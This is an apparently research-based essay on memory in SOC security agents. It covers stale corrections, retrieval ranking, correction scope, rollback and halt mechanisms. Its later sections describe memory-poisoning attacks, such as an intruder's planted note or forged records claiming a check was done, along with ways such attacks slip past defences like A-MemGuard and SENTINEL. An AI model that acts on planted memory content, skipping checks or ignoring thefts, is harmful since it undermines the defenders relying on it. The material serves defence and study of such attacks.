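Even when an agent reports a correction as "saved", the memory may not have been updated properly. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested software that gives agents a lasting memory, using public facts that change over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. In one release of Mem0, an update could attach a new label to an entry but leave the old text in place. A later release removed the step that decided whether to add a new entry or update an existing one.

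Another product, Graphiti, marked 157 of 179 outdated entries as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. It put the current fact first for only 35% of questions, compared with 83% when Murshed made the search use the marks. These product tests covered only 150 facts, and the percentages may not carry over to a SOC. Someone who checked only that the update had gone through would have missed these failures.

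Software may also rewrite a correction after the analyst has saved it. *Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run background processes that consolidate and rewrite what their assistants remember about users. In Murshed's tests, a product called LangMem sometimes merged old and new facts into a chronology when a larger model managed the memory. A second model then answered 61% of questions correctly from that memory, compared with 83% when a smaller model had managed it. A SOC that allows this consolidation should exclude analysts' corrections from it, or at least show analysts the new wording.

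### Why the agent may never read the correction

Many agents search memory by similarity. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how similar the alert's embedding is to that of each stored record. A score close to 1 means the texts are very similar.

Suppose the agent reads the five records most similar to the backup alert. Case memory holds twelve similar cases labelled as theft. Four were real, and eight are the agent's own false alarms about the backup server. All twelve have similarity scores between 0.88 and 0.93. The correction scores 0.86 because it describes a scheduled job and a server move, while the alert and the theft cases describe a large upload at night. The correction ranks thirteenth, so the agent reads five cases labelled as theft and never sees it.

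The similarity score does not depend on who wrote a record, when they wrote it, or whether it is true. In Murshed's main test, with 468 changing facts, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Every version of a fact names the same person or organisation as the question, so small differences in wording decide which version ranks first.

The agent could read thirteen records instead of five, but it would then see the correction next to twelve records that point the other way. Other remedies change which records compete:

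| Remedy | What the agent reads the next night | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five records labelled theft | The correction has no effect |
| Reserve one place for corrections | Four records labelled theft and the correction | The wrong records are still in memory |
| Retire the eight false alarms | Four real thefts and the correction | One more similar theft would push the correction out |
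| Look up the server by name and retire its false alarms | The correction first, then similar cases | The software must recognise every name for the server |

The simplest way to give corrections priority is to add a bonus to their scores. A bonus of 0.08 would lift this one to 0.94 and put it first. But it would also lift corrections about other servers, which could crowd out the evidence in a memory with hundreds of corrections. The system can avoid this by reserving one place for the best-matching correction, provided it passes a minimum similarity.

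Sorting by date is another form of priority. When Murshed took the two most similar entries and put the newer one first, the current fact came first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. This would not help with the backup server, because sorting only reorders the entries the search finds. The agent might also store another false alarm on the ninth night, and that entry would be newer than the correction.

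A better first result didn't always improve the answers, either. After the re-sorting, accuracy fell from 56% to 33% for Qwen2.5-14B and rose from 61% to 68% for GLM-4.6. When Murshed showed each entry's year, both models answered at least 94% of questions correctly, with or without re-sorting. Showing dates takes almost no effort, so a SOC should do it whichever remedy it chooses.

Retiring old entries keeps contradictory versions of a fact out of the model's input. When the software overwrote outdated versions, both models answered at least 97% of questions correctly, even without dates. But the software must first recognise that two entries describe the same fact. Exact name matching put the current fact first 97% of the time when every entry used the full name, and 17% of the time when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Matching could fail in the same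 way for a server recorded as a network name, a numeric address and "the new backup box".

Automatic retirement can also remove too much. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With a larger model, it was the most accurate memory system in the test (98% correct). With a smaller one, it deleted some facts about people the new entry didn't mention, and searches returned no version of 13% of the facts. In the backup case, a model that deletes too readily might remove the records of the four real thefts, which are still useful for judging other uploads. Marking the eight false alarms as superseded is safer than deleting them, since auditors may need the history.

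Looking up facts by name avoids having to rank them by similarity. When an alert mentions a server, the software fetches the current entries for that server, however they are worded. Murshed had the software identify names both when storing entries and when searching. With short forms of names, this put the current fact first 83% of the time, compared with 71% when the software identified names only at storage. Adding a list of known aliases raised it to 91%. Many SOCs already have a similar list in their machine inventory.

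Lookup works best together with retirement, because the eight false alarms also carry the server's name. Murshed compared two systems that always ranked the same entry first, but one also listed outdated versions below it. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 33% of questions correctly from the results with outdated versions and 98% from the results without them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68% and 98%.

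Looking up the backup job by server name would not have prevented the first night's mistake, because its history was stored under the old server's name. The SOC has to give the job its own identifier so that knowledge about it carries over when it moves to another server.

Murshed's test left out statements that explicitly call an earlier one wrong, as analysts' corrections often do. "This was not a theft" may be easier for a model to follow than two dated statements that disagree, but these results can't confirm that.

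### When old cases outweigh the correction

An agent may read the correction and still base its verdict on the old cases. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* by giving models numbered statements and telling them that higher numbers replace lower ones. One statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one changed the name to Thomas Kyd.

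For each of 74 questions, the models saw four statements. In one version, these were the latest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact took the place of one unrelated statement:

| Model | Correct without the outdated fact | Correct with the outdated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 errors repeated the outdated fact. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), although the latest fact was always present. This is another reason not to solve the retrieval problem by having the agent read more records.

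The updates were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *Figaro*. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of the outdated statement from that of the model's prior knowledge. Prior knowledge may also sway a security agent, since a model that has read many accounts of data theft probably associates large night-time uploads with intruders. Both models are also small by current standards, and the larger one made far fewer mistakes.

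The backup case is also complicated because the records of the four real thefts and the correction are all true. The agent has to recognize that the thefts involved other machines and the correction is about this one, rather than decide which record is current.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied updates that make an old memory invalid without saying so. In one of their examples, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes. Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and asks three kinds of question about each. Here are equivalents for the backup server, if the agent has read only that the old server was switched off on Tuesday:

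| What the question tests | Equivalent in the backup case |
|---|---|
| Whether the model knows the old belief no longer holds | "Does the old server still run the nightly backup?" |
| Whether it rejects a question that assumes the old belief | "Since the old server runs the backup, who is uploading from the new one?" |
| Whether it acts on the update without a reminder | The 02:00 alert arrives, and the agent has to reach a verdict |

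The best model got 55.2% right overall. Chao and colleagues found that systems often retrieved the new information but did not act on it. Their scenarios concern everyday life, and models released since May 2026 may do better. An analyst can make the task much easier by writing out the consequence. For example, the analyst can follow "The backup moved to this server" with "so expect an upload of about 40 GB to this provider at 02:00", so that the agent doesn't have to work out what the move means for tonight's alert.

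### How far a correction should reach

A correction can also be too broad. If the analyst writes "Uploads from the backup server are benign", the nightly alarm stops, and so does any alarm about an intruder who copies data from that server. Backup servers hold copies of files from many other machines, so they are a good target for data theft.

A narrower correction would be "This job, to this provider, at 02:00, is expected until the next review." The two differ as soon as something unusual happens:

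| Upload from the backup server | Broad correction | Narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job, usual provider, 02:00 | Benign, correctly | Benign, correctly |
| An intruder, another provider, 03:30 | Benign, wrongly | Does not apply, so the agent investigates |
| The backup job, usual provider, rerun at 14:00 after a failure | Benign, correctly | Does not apply, so a false alarm is possible |
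| An unknown program, after the backup has moved elsewhere and the review date has passed | Benign, wrongly | Has expired, so the agent investigates |

The narrow version could raise a false alarm at 14:00, but this is usually the better mistake to risk, because false alarms are easier to catch than missed thefts.

A correction therefore needs an expiry date and conditions of use, which are facts the agent must confirm before relying on it. The agent may use a correction with conditions C and expiry date e for alert x′ on date t only if x′ meets every condition in C and t ≤ e.

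Conditions help only if the agent can check them. The agent can't confirm "this job" from flow data, because they don't show which program sent the traffic or whose account received it. To confirm it, the agent needs the backup program's log or a record of the processes running on the server. If it can't get either, it should treat the condition as unmet and escalate.

Conditions can also be too tight. A correction that allows uploads of up to 50 GB covers a 40 GB backup, but if the backup grows by 2% a month, it will exceed the limit within a year. The alarm will then return, which is annoying but gives someone a reason to check the entry.

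It is often unclear how widely a person meant a correction to apply. Ai gives the example of a user who rejects a travel plan. The rejection could apply to that trip, that traveller, a group of travellers or everyone. An analyst who marks the upload as benign could likewise mean this upload, this job, this server or all backups. The software can't determine which from the override alone, so it should ask the analyst instead of having a model guess.

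Ai also separates facts from preferences, since a corrected fact should affect only the tasks that use it, while a corrected preference may change many. The analyst's entry mixes the two. It will always be true that the job moved on Tuesday, but the instruction to expect a 02:00 upload holds only until the job moves again. The SOC can store them as two entries and give only the instruction an expiry date.

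When a correction expires, the software should stop applying it but keep it on record for the reviewer. With N active corrections that each last T days, about N/T come up for review each day. A SOC with 300 corrections and a 90-day limit would review three or four a day, which takes less than ten minutes if each needs two minutes to check a ticket. A change to the job or the server should trigger a review sooner.

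### Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent

Microsoft's agent, the phishing agent from Bono's trial under a new name, shows how a commercial product handles corrections. As of mid-May 2026, it examined emails that users had reported as suspicious and, in a preview version, some cloud and identity alerts. It closes false alarms itself and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat.

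Its documentation separates overriding a verdict from teaching the agent:

1. The analyst changes the alert's classification and enters a reason. If they save at this point, the software logs the reason for auditing, and the agent does not learn from it.
2. To go further, the analyst selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent" and asks for an evaluation.
3. The agent turns the feedback into a lesson and shows it to the analyst. The software checks that the feedback is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback.
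4. If the lesson matches what the analyst meant, they save it to the agent's memory.
5. When a similar alert arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict.

Analysts can give feedback only once per alert, and only on email and collaboration alerts. Microsoft added cloud and identity alerts when it expanded the older phishing agent, but it did not extend the teaching feature to them, so an analyst could not use it for the backup server. A lesson can also only steer the agent towards a verdict of phishing or not malicious, so the analyst can't teach it to be less certain.

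The preview lets the analyst catch a mistranslated correction before it does any harm, but it helps little with the later steps. The analyst sees the lesson's wording, but the documentation describes no way to see which past alerts the lesson would have changed. The conflict check compares new feedback with old feedback, so a false lesson passes if no earlier feedback contradicts it. If the old lesson is the wrong one, the software flags the conflict, and the analyst has to reword the new lesson or have the old one rejected.

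Rejecting a lesson requires the Security Administrator role, while teaching the agent requires only permissions equal to the agent's. This stops one analyst from discarding a colleague's lesson. But an analyst who saves a bad lesson overnight may have to wait for an administrator to withdraw it, and can't submit a better one from the same alert.

A management page shows the analyst's original words, the lesson the agent drew from them, who submitted the feedback and when, and whether the lesson is in use, not in use or in conflict. Rejected lessons stay on the page for auditing. Administrators can only handle entries one at a time, and removing the agent deletes all feedback, so a SOC that has given it a lot of feedback should keep its own copy.

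Microsoft advises analysts to give specific feedback, such as naming the domain that benefits emails must come from, and to avoid vague phrases such as "authorized providers". But a specific lesson can still be too broad. One of Microsoft's own examples of good feedback treats any email with a billing request in the subject line as phishing, which would also flag a genuine invoice from a new supplier. The documentation mentions no expiry date for lessons and gives no figures on how often they change later verdicts or whether those changes are right.

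### Looking after the whole memory

Correcting entries one at a time works only if people find the wrong ones. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), *VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) and *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describe ways to manage a whole memory, and they give people very different roles.

Satta Chiris and Mishra designed AURA to score the risk of an agent's actions and remember the scores. For each action, it rates several kinds of risk, such as harm to privacy or difficulty of reversal, in each relevant context. The total is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

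γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_{c|d} s_{c,d}) / Σ_d u_d

Here s is the risk score from 0 to 1 for risk type d in context c, u is the weight of the risk type, and p is the weight of the context within that risk type. If a new action exactly matches a stored one, AURA reuses the old score. If the match is close, it recalculates only the parts that differ.

People can view, add, edit and delete stored entries, change them in bulk, and set them to expire. These controls matter because one wrong score can affect every later match. Suppose AURA rated isolating the new server as low-risk before the backup moved there. It could reuse that rating for months unless someone edited it or the description of the action changed.

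AURA also rejects new entries that are too similar to existing ones, to avoid duplicates. It might therefore reject a correction that closely resembles the record it is meant to fix, so an analyst should edit the old record instead of adding a second one.

The only result Satta Chiris and Mishra report is a worked example in which an agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted website. AURA scores the action 58 out of 100, and the agent stops to confirm the email address and verify the user. They did not measure whether human edits to the memory make an agent safer.

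Nguyen and colleagues did test human review. In their system, an agent learned lessons from 50 practice tasks in office software, experts checked those lessons, and the software then froze the memory. On 36 PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use agent succeeded 25% of the time without memory, 47.2% with the unchecked lessons, and about 52% after the experts' corrections. Most of the improvement came from the unchecked lessons. The step from 47% to 52% amounts to about two more successes, which could easily be chance.

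Experienced reviewers took about 8.4 seconds to check each entry with a tool that highlighted doubtful phrases, compared with 72 seconds using a spreadsheet. Of 60 deliberately harmful instructions, 13 got past the automatic filters, and reviewers removed all 13.

At that speed, checking 10,000 new cases a day would take about 23 hours, or three eight-hour shifts. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with an agent that adds thousands of memories a day. Security cases would also take longer to check. An expert can see at once that a keyboard shortcut is wrong, but a reviewer would have to find the change ticket to learn that "the backup server sent stolen data to an outside provider" is false. Freezing the memory is awkward too, because the agent could not learn about Tuesday's move until the next review.

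Wang and colleagues' MemGuard uses a model to do the checking. Each memory is a record with a state, a confidence level, conditions for its use, links to conflicting records and a history of how often it helped. The checking model rates each finished task from 0 to 1. A lesson from the task becomes active only if its rating is at least 0.70 and the confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise the software rejects it, keeps it as provisional or stores it as a warning. These ratings stay with the record and affect how easily the agent retrieves it, which record takes precedence in a conflict and when the software archives it.

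Wang and colleagues compared this with other memory systems on four benchmarks with four models, and MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was on website tasks with Qwen-3.5-Plus:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 44.2% |
| ReasoningBank, the best earlier memory system in the comparison | 50.5% |
| Checking each memory once, when it enters | 52.0% |
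| MemGuard | 58.4% |
| MemGuard without merging, conflict handling and archiving | 52.0% |

The gain over ReasoningBank was smaller on command-line and software tasks, at 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The results support maintaining memory continuously rather than checking it only once, at entry, which achieved much less in this setting.

They don't show that the checking model would detect the backup mistake. It gets only the information the agent gets, such as error messages and confirmations, and the command to isolate the server would report success. In a sample of 800 decisions, the checking models' judgements matched the researchers' 83% to 86% of the time. MemGuard also settles conflicts by rating, confidence, age and use, and gives no priority to an analyst's correction, so a false alarm with high confidence could override one. A SOC that adopted this design would need a rule that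 the agent's records can't override a person's correction. Wang and colleagues say that high-risk uses should include human review and a way to roll back changes.

### Testing a correction

Before 02:00, the SOC can check whether a correction works by replaying the saved backup alert with and without it, as in the earlier test of the old thefts' influence. The replay runs with containment actions switched off, and its results are not stored as new cases.

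It should also replay altered alerts, for example with a different provider, a different hour or a date after the correction expires. The agent should now classify the original alert as benign, but the altered ones should still prompt an investigation. Each alert needs many replays, since even 20 correct results in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

If the agent still classifies the original alert as malicious, the trace shows where the correction failed. If the correction is missing from the retrieved records, the analyst has to fix its name, its priority or the records that outrank it, and firmer wording is unlikely to help. If the agent retrieved the correction but ignored it, the analyst can state the consequence more plainly or retire the false alarms beside it. The SOC should keep these replays and rerun them after every update to the model or the memory software,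 since an update like Mem0's could stop corrections from working without an error message.

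## Protecting and undoing changes to memory

A case memory that analysts can easily correct is also easy for other people to change. A tired analyst may save a lesson that is too broad, and an insider may add one that hides their activity. Stricter controls reduce these risks but also delay the corrections that stop false alarms.

Outsiders can also plant false entries in an agent's memory, an attack called memory poisoning, and may not need access to the memory to do so. A security agent spends much of its time reading text that attackers can write, such as emails, file names and some log entries. Suppose an intruder is stealing data from a server through nightly uploads and leaves a note there saying that the uploads are approved backups. If the agent reads the note during an investigation and stores it as a fact, that memory could lead it to ignore the theft later.

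### How far false entries get

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, followed malicious instructions through 310 test cases about coding, office work and daily life. In each case, an agent met the instruction during one task and later received an ordinary task in which following it would do harm. They ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model:

| Stage | Share of all cases that got this far |
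|---|---|
| The memory system accepted a new entry | 91.1% |
| The malicious content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieved it during the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% |
| The harm followed | 50.3% |

Storage and search filtered out very little. The biggest drop came when the agent decided whether to act on what it had retrieved. The later tasks gave the agent a natural reason to look up the planted entry, so 50.3% is not an estimate of how often real attacks would work. A language model judged most of the stages, and its judgments matched human labels about 91% of the time.

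In one of the paper's examples, a supplier's document contains a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the date, so in July it could send money to an obsolete account. Likewise, an agent that stores a security lesson without its expiry date could apply the lesson after it has expired.

False entries also don't go away by themselves. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of past successes in a data-analysis agent's memory and report that the records kept influencing later sessions until someone purged them.

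### Labels, signatures and separate stores

The simplest defence is a provenance label that records where each entry came from. The software has to set the label itself, rather than let the writer of the entry choose it. Otherwise, an intruder who can write to the memory could mark a false entry as the agent's own work, and the label would make it look more trustworthy.

A signature protects the label and the content from later changes. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle security system that keeps signed records of past incidents. The software tags every record with its source and computes a short code (an HMAC) from the record and a secret key. Whenever the agent looks up a past incident, the software recomputes the code and checks the source before the record can influence a decision. Someone who edits the database without the key can't produce a matching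 code. But anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, so an intruder who takes over the program holding the key can sign false records.

CyberLLM also limits what a precedent can do. It measures how much two incidents resemble each other by the detection rules they triggered:

similarity = rules triggered by both / rules triggered by either

If the similarity is above 0.5 and a stronger response worked last time, the precedent can raise the response, but no precedent can lower it. A planted record therefore can't stop the agent from acting. In the backup case, though, this approach would make matters worse. The earlier false alarm triggered the same rules, and isolating the server did stop the upload, so the record could count as a success. The analyst's correction would have no effect because it lowers the response. A SOC could adapt the rule so that only entries approved by a person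 can lower a verdict.

Petrovic and colleagues tested how well their system finds flaws in vehicle software. Those results don't show whether the incident store resists poisoning.

A false entry can also carry a valid signature. If the agent summarises the intruder's note and signs the summary, the signature correctly shows that the agent wrote it. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) therefore record what each entry came from as well as who signed it. Their software links every new entry to the entries that influenced it and gives each link a weight. An entry counts as untrusted if it traces back to outside text through a chain of links whose weights are all at or above a threshold. The agent can still read untrusted entries, but the software blocks sensitive actions based on them.

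In simulations that used scripted behaviour rather than a live model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and signatures with lineage stopped all three. The influence threshold is hard to set because influence fades as the agent summarises its own summaries. In one test, the first link weighed 0.9 and each later link weighed 0.7 times as much as the one before, so the fifth weighed about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would catch the first link but miss the fifth. The design also assumes that the intruder can't steal keys or alter the software on the agent's host.

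Keeping text the agent has observed in one store and facts an analyst has approved in another would make the distinction easier for analysts to see. The agent can use the intruder's note as a reason to look for a change ticket, but it can treat the upload as expected only if a fact in the approved store supports that. The agent can't simply discard untrusted text, because much of the evidence of an attack comes from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which heavier penalties on untrusted sources improved accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

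The arrangement depends on how carefully people move entries from one store to the other. Lin and colleagues also cite a study in which agents sometimes recorded a claim more confidently than the user had stated it. An analyst should therefore see the original text, "a file on the server says so", before approving the entry "this server's uploads are approved".

### Why agreement among memories can mislead

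Some false entries look harmless on their own, so *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with related memories. The agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory, and the software filters out any memory that leads to reasoning at odds with the consensus. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard also turns the rejected reasoning into lessons, which the agent consults before later actions.

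This works when false entries are a minority. Suppose the agent retrieves five memories. If one is false, it stands out against four true ones. If three are false, the two true ones stand out, and the software may remove them. When a share q of the similar entries is false and the search picks five at random, the chance of a false majority is:

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

This is 16% when 30% of the entries are false, and 84% when 70% are. An attacker can do better than random by making false entries resemble the alerts they are meant to influence.

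The backup case shows that this can happen without an attacker. After eight false alarms, the analyst's correction differs from the other records, and a consensus check might remove it. *A-MemGuard* itself warns of this kind of self-reinforcing cycle. *MemForm* (2026) also notes that the check is undefined for a single record, so the version tested there skips the check in that case without treating the record as safe.

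Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested what happens when false entries support one another. The entries claimed that the agent had already carried out a required check. An attack succeeded if an agent that acted carefully with an empty memory skipped the check after the poisoning. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, with A-MemGuard in its cheaper mode:

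| Agent's task | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing patient records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping online | 48% | 38% | 0% |

Attacks worked less often when the agent had other evidence, such as search results or product listings. This is a good reason for a security agent to check the current evidence before it closes an alert, even if its memory records that someone has already done so.

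SENTINEL, the researchers' own defence, screens memory entries in five layers. The first four are a search for forbidden words, source labels, a limit on untrusted sources and a second search for suspicious wording. The fifth looks for signs of forged reasoning, such as an entry that cites more past cases than the memory contains. It averages five signals, each between 0 and 1, and rejects the entry if the average exceeds 0.5.

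In these tests, removing any one of the first four layers changed nothing, but removing the fifth brought the attack's success rate back to 100%. The researchers had built the fifth layer partly from the wording of their own attack, and it gave little protection when they reworded the attack to avoid it. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 legitimate entries, but its true error rate could still be as high as 0.9%, or about 90 wrongly rejected entries a day in a SOC that stores 10,000 a day.

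Counting sources instead of entries would address the majority problem more directly. The same agent wrote all eight false alarms, so a check that counted them as one would find no majority against the correction. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) takes a related approach to attacks from a few accounts, a data feed or a compromised internal writer, looking for coordination in the entries' metadata as well as in their text.

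Using a language model to audit every retrieved memory slows each step of an investigation. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small classifier trained to detect when a memory pulls the agent away from its original task. The classifier ran 20.6% faster than a language-model auditor on a question-answering benchmark.

### Who may change a lesson

The agent and any analyst should be able to propose a lesson, but the agent should never approve one. Otherwise, text written by an attacker could become an approved fact without anyone reading it. An analyst's lesson may also need a second person's approval, depending on how much harm the lesson could do.

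Let q be the chance that a proposed lesson is wrong, r the chance that a second reviewer notices, H the expected harm from a wrong lesson while it is in force, and w the cost of the delay plus the reviewer's time. A second review is worthwhile if:

q × r × H > w

Suppose 10% of lessons are wrong, a second reviewer catches 60% of those, and waiting until morning for the review does 2 units of harm, in the same invented units as the approval examples. For the narrow lesson about one job, one provider and one hour, the harm from a wrong lesson, H, might be 5. A second review then prevents 0.3 units of harm on average, which isn't worth the wait. For "uploads from the backup server are benign", H might be 200, so the review prevents 12 units on average and is worth the wait.

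Second reviewers may accept what a colleague has written without checking it. If they caught only 13.6% of wrong lessons, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, reviewing the broad lesson would save 2.7, barely more than the review requires. The second reviewer should therefore look up the change ticket independently.

A second approval makes most sense for lessons that lower verdicts on critical systems, cover many machines or have no early expiry date. Requiring one also makes it harder for an insider to act alone. If only one analyst is on duty overnight, the software can apply a narrow version of the lesson for that night and hold the permanent one until a colleague reviews it.

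Removing a lesson can be urgent as well. Any analyst should be able to immediately suspend a lesson that tells the agent to ignore something, because this only brings back false alarms. Suspending a lesson that tells the agent to watch for a known attack could let the attack through, so it should require a second reviewer. Microsoft lets only security administrators reject a lesson, which suits lessons about known attacks better than lessons about what to ignore. Its automatic conflict check doesn't replace a second reviewer.

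### Finding what a wrong lesson affected

Deleting a wrong lesson leaves behind the verdicts, summaries and further lessons that the agent based on it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing a source, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records were still available to the agent.

Suppose an analyst saves the broad lesson about the backup server, and the agent uses it to close six cases in two weeks. When a different server later uploads data, the agent sees cases 2 and 5 as precedents and closes two more alerts, cases 7 and 8. The lesson is missing from the traces of these two cases because it mentions only the backup server. An engineer who searched the traces for the lesson would find the first six cases but miss the two it influenced indirectly.

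A lineage record solves this by storing a link from each entry to everything the agent used to produce it. If F is the set of wrong entries, the affected set is:

C(F) = F and every record reachable from F by following the links forward

Here C(F) contains the lesson and eight cases:

| Record | Link | What the SOC does |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson | Starting point | Withdraws it and writes a narrower one |
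| Cases 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | The lesson | Finds the backup job in the backup program's log, so the benign verdicts stand |
| Case 5 | The lesson | Finds an upload to another provider at 03:30 and reopens the case as a possible theft |
| Case 7 | Case 2 | Investigates again, because a backup on one server says little about another |
| Case 8 | Case 5 | Reopens it urgently, because its only precedent may have been a theft |

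Zhao and colleagues first withdraw the whole set of affected records, then rebuild what they can from valid sources, and return a record to use only after it passes a set of checks. The order matters because if the records stayed available during the repair, the agent could close a ninth case based on case 5. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar method that reruns only the affected steps of an agent's work, using the repaired memory. Lin and colleagues note that some faults still came back after this kind of repair.

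When the links were complete, the method of Zhao and colleagues left no affected records in use, because the software is designed to withdraw everything the links reach. In the tool-use tests, though, it could return only 45% of the records it tried to restore after a correction, and 22% after a deletion. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, because one missing link can prevent the software from reaching everything beyond it.

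Recording every source the agent read avoids gaps but makes the affected set larger, since the agent reads many entries that don't change its verdict. The affected set also grows when each summary covers more material. In Lin and colleagues' LinEra system, deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. A lesson drawn from three cases is therefore much easier to repair than one drawn from a month of alerts.

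### Restoring a snapshot

The SOC can instead restore a copy of the whole memory from before the wrong lesson. This needs no lineage, and it is the better choice if an intruder has had access and nobody knows which entries they changed. But if analysts have added 30 good corrections in the past two weeks, restoring the old copy removes those too, and the false alarms they fixed will return. The SOC would also still have to work out which cases to reopen. Case 5, a possible theft, would stay closed in the ticket system even though the memory was clean.

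A SOC can reduce the damage by restoring the snapshot, then checking each correction in a log and adding back the good ones. It also has to reapply later deletions. Lin and colleagues include this in their definition of a valid rollback, because restoring an old copy could otherwise bring back a lesson that someone has since rejected, or personal data that the company had to erase. The snapshot has to predate the poisoning, which may have begun long before anyone noticed.

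Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept every required good memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the rate was 93% in one agent program and 24% in another, so a SOC needs to test the exact combination it uses.

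*memorywire* (2026) uses a score that captures the same trade-off. After planting 30 false entries in a memory, its developers measured the share of false content removed (E), the usefulness kept (U) and the resistance to the false content coming back (B):

score = B × 2EU / (E + U)

Wiping the memory scores zero because U is zero, and doing nothing scores zero because E is zero. Detectors that looked only for suspicious content scored 0.036 because the false entries read like ordinary facts. Provenance was the most effective tool for recovery, but the developers tested their own software on their own benchmark.

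### Replaying past cases before a lesson takes effect

A SOC can catch some wrong lessons before they do damage by also running the replay test for corrections on past cases with known outcomes. The software shows the reviewer every verdict that the proposed lesson changes. During each replay, it must hide that case's record, and anything derived from it, from the agent. Otherwise the agent can look up the answer, and the test will show only that the agent can find old records.

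The broad backup lesson could pass this test. The four real thefts in case memory involved other machines, so a lesson about the backup server wouldn't change their verdicts. The replay would show fewer false alarms and no missed thefts. To expose the problem, an engineer has to make a new case, for example by copying the evidence from a real theft and changing the machine to the backup server.

The recorded outcomes may be wrong too. If the SOC once closed a real data theft as a backup job, a lesson that repeats the mistake will score well in the replay. The test set should favour cases that someone confirmed with outside evidence, such as a change ticket or a full investigation, even if this makes the set much smaller.

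The type of check also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that checking only the format of rebuilt records let through 88.6% of the bad ones, while checking only task performance let through 29.8%. No bad records passed the full set of checks in their tests, but they warn that a record that passes may still be wrong in a situation the tests don't cover. A planted lesson may be written for such a situation, so a lesson that passes should still have an expiry date and a lineage record.

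## Halt: stopping the agent at once

Suppose the company moves the backups of 200 more servers in one week. The agent still has its false records of theft, so it mistakes the new uploads for thefts and begins isolating 40 servers a minute. Overriding the verdicts one at a time would take too long, and a memory correction would affect only later searches. The analyst needs a halt, a command that stops the agent from taking further steps, whatever it is doing.

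In practice, people use the word for several kinds of stop:

| Kind of halt | What the software does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing before the next step | Lets the current step finish and starts no other | The current step, which may contain many isolations |
| Cancelling a running step | Tells the tool to abandon its work | Commands the tool has already passed to other equipment |
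| Revoking credentials | Withdraws the agent's passwords, keys and access tokens | The agent's reasoning, and any access that doesn't need those credentials |
| Ending the process | Shuts down the agent's program | Jobs the agent started on other machines |
| Dropping to advice-only mode | Removes permission to change anything, but not permission to read | Investigation and recommendations |

Advice-only mode is only a partial halt, because the agent keeps reading and reasoning.

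Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately, because some equipment accepts an access token (a temporary pass) until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If the token has four minutes left, the agent could isolate another 160 servers after the analyst revokes its access. Tokens for containment actions should therefore last a minute or less, or the equipment should check each one with the system that issued it.

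### Stop categories for machines

Engineers faced a similar choice with factory machines. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

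Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning without power, while a powered motor could brake it. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, designers choose the stop category by assessing the risk, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. wenglor's *Stop Category* lists categories 0 and 1 as suitable in an emergency but rules out category 2.

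Ending the agent's process resembles category 0. It is quick, but it may interrupt a change halfway and lose any unsaved part of the trace. Settling the current step and then revoking the agent's access resembles category 1. A pause resembles category 2, since the agent keeps its credentials and could act again if the pause failed.

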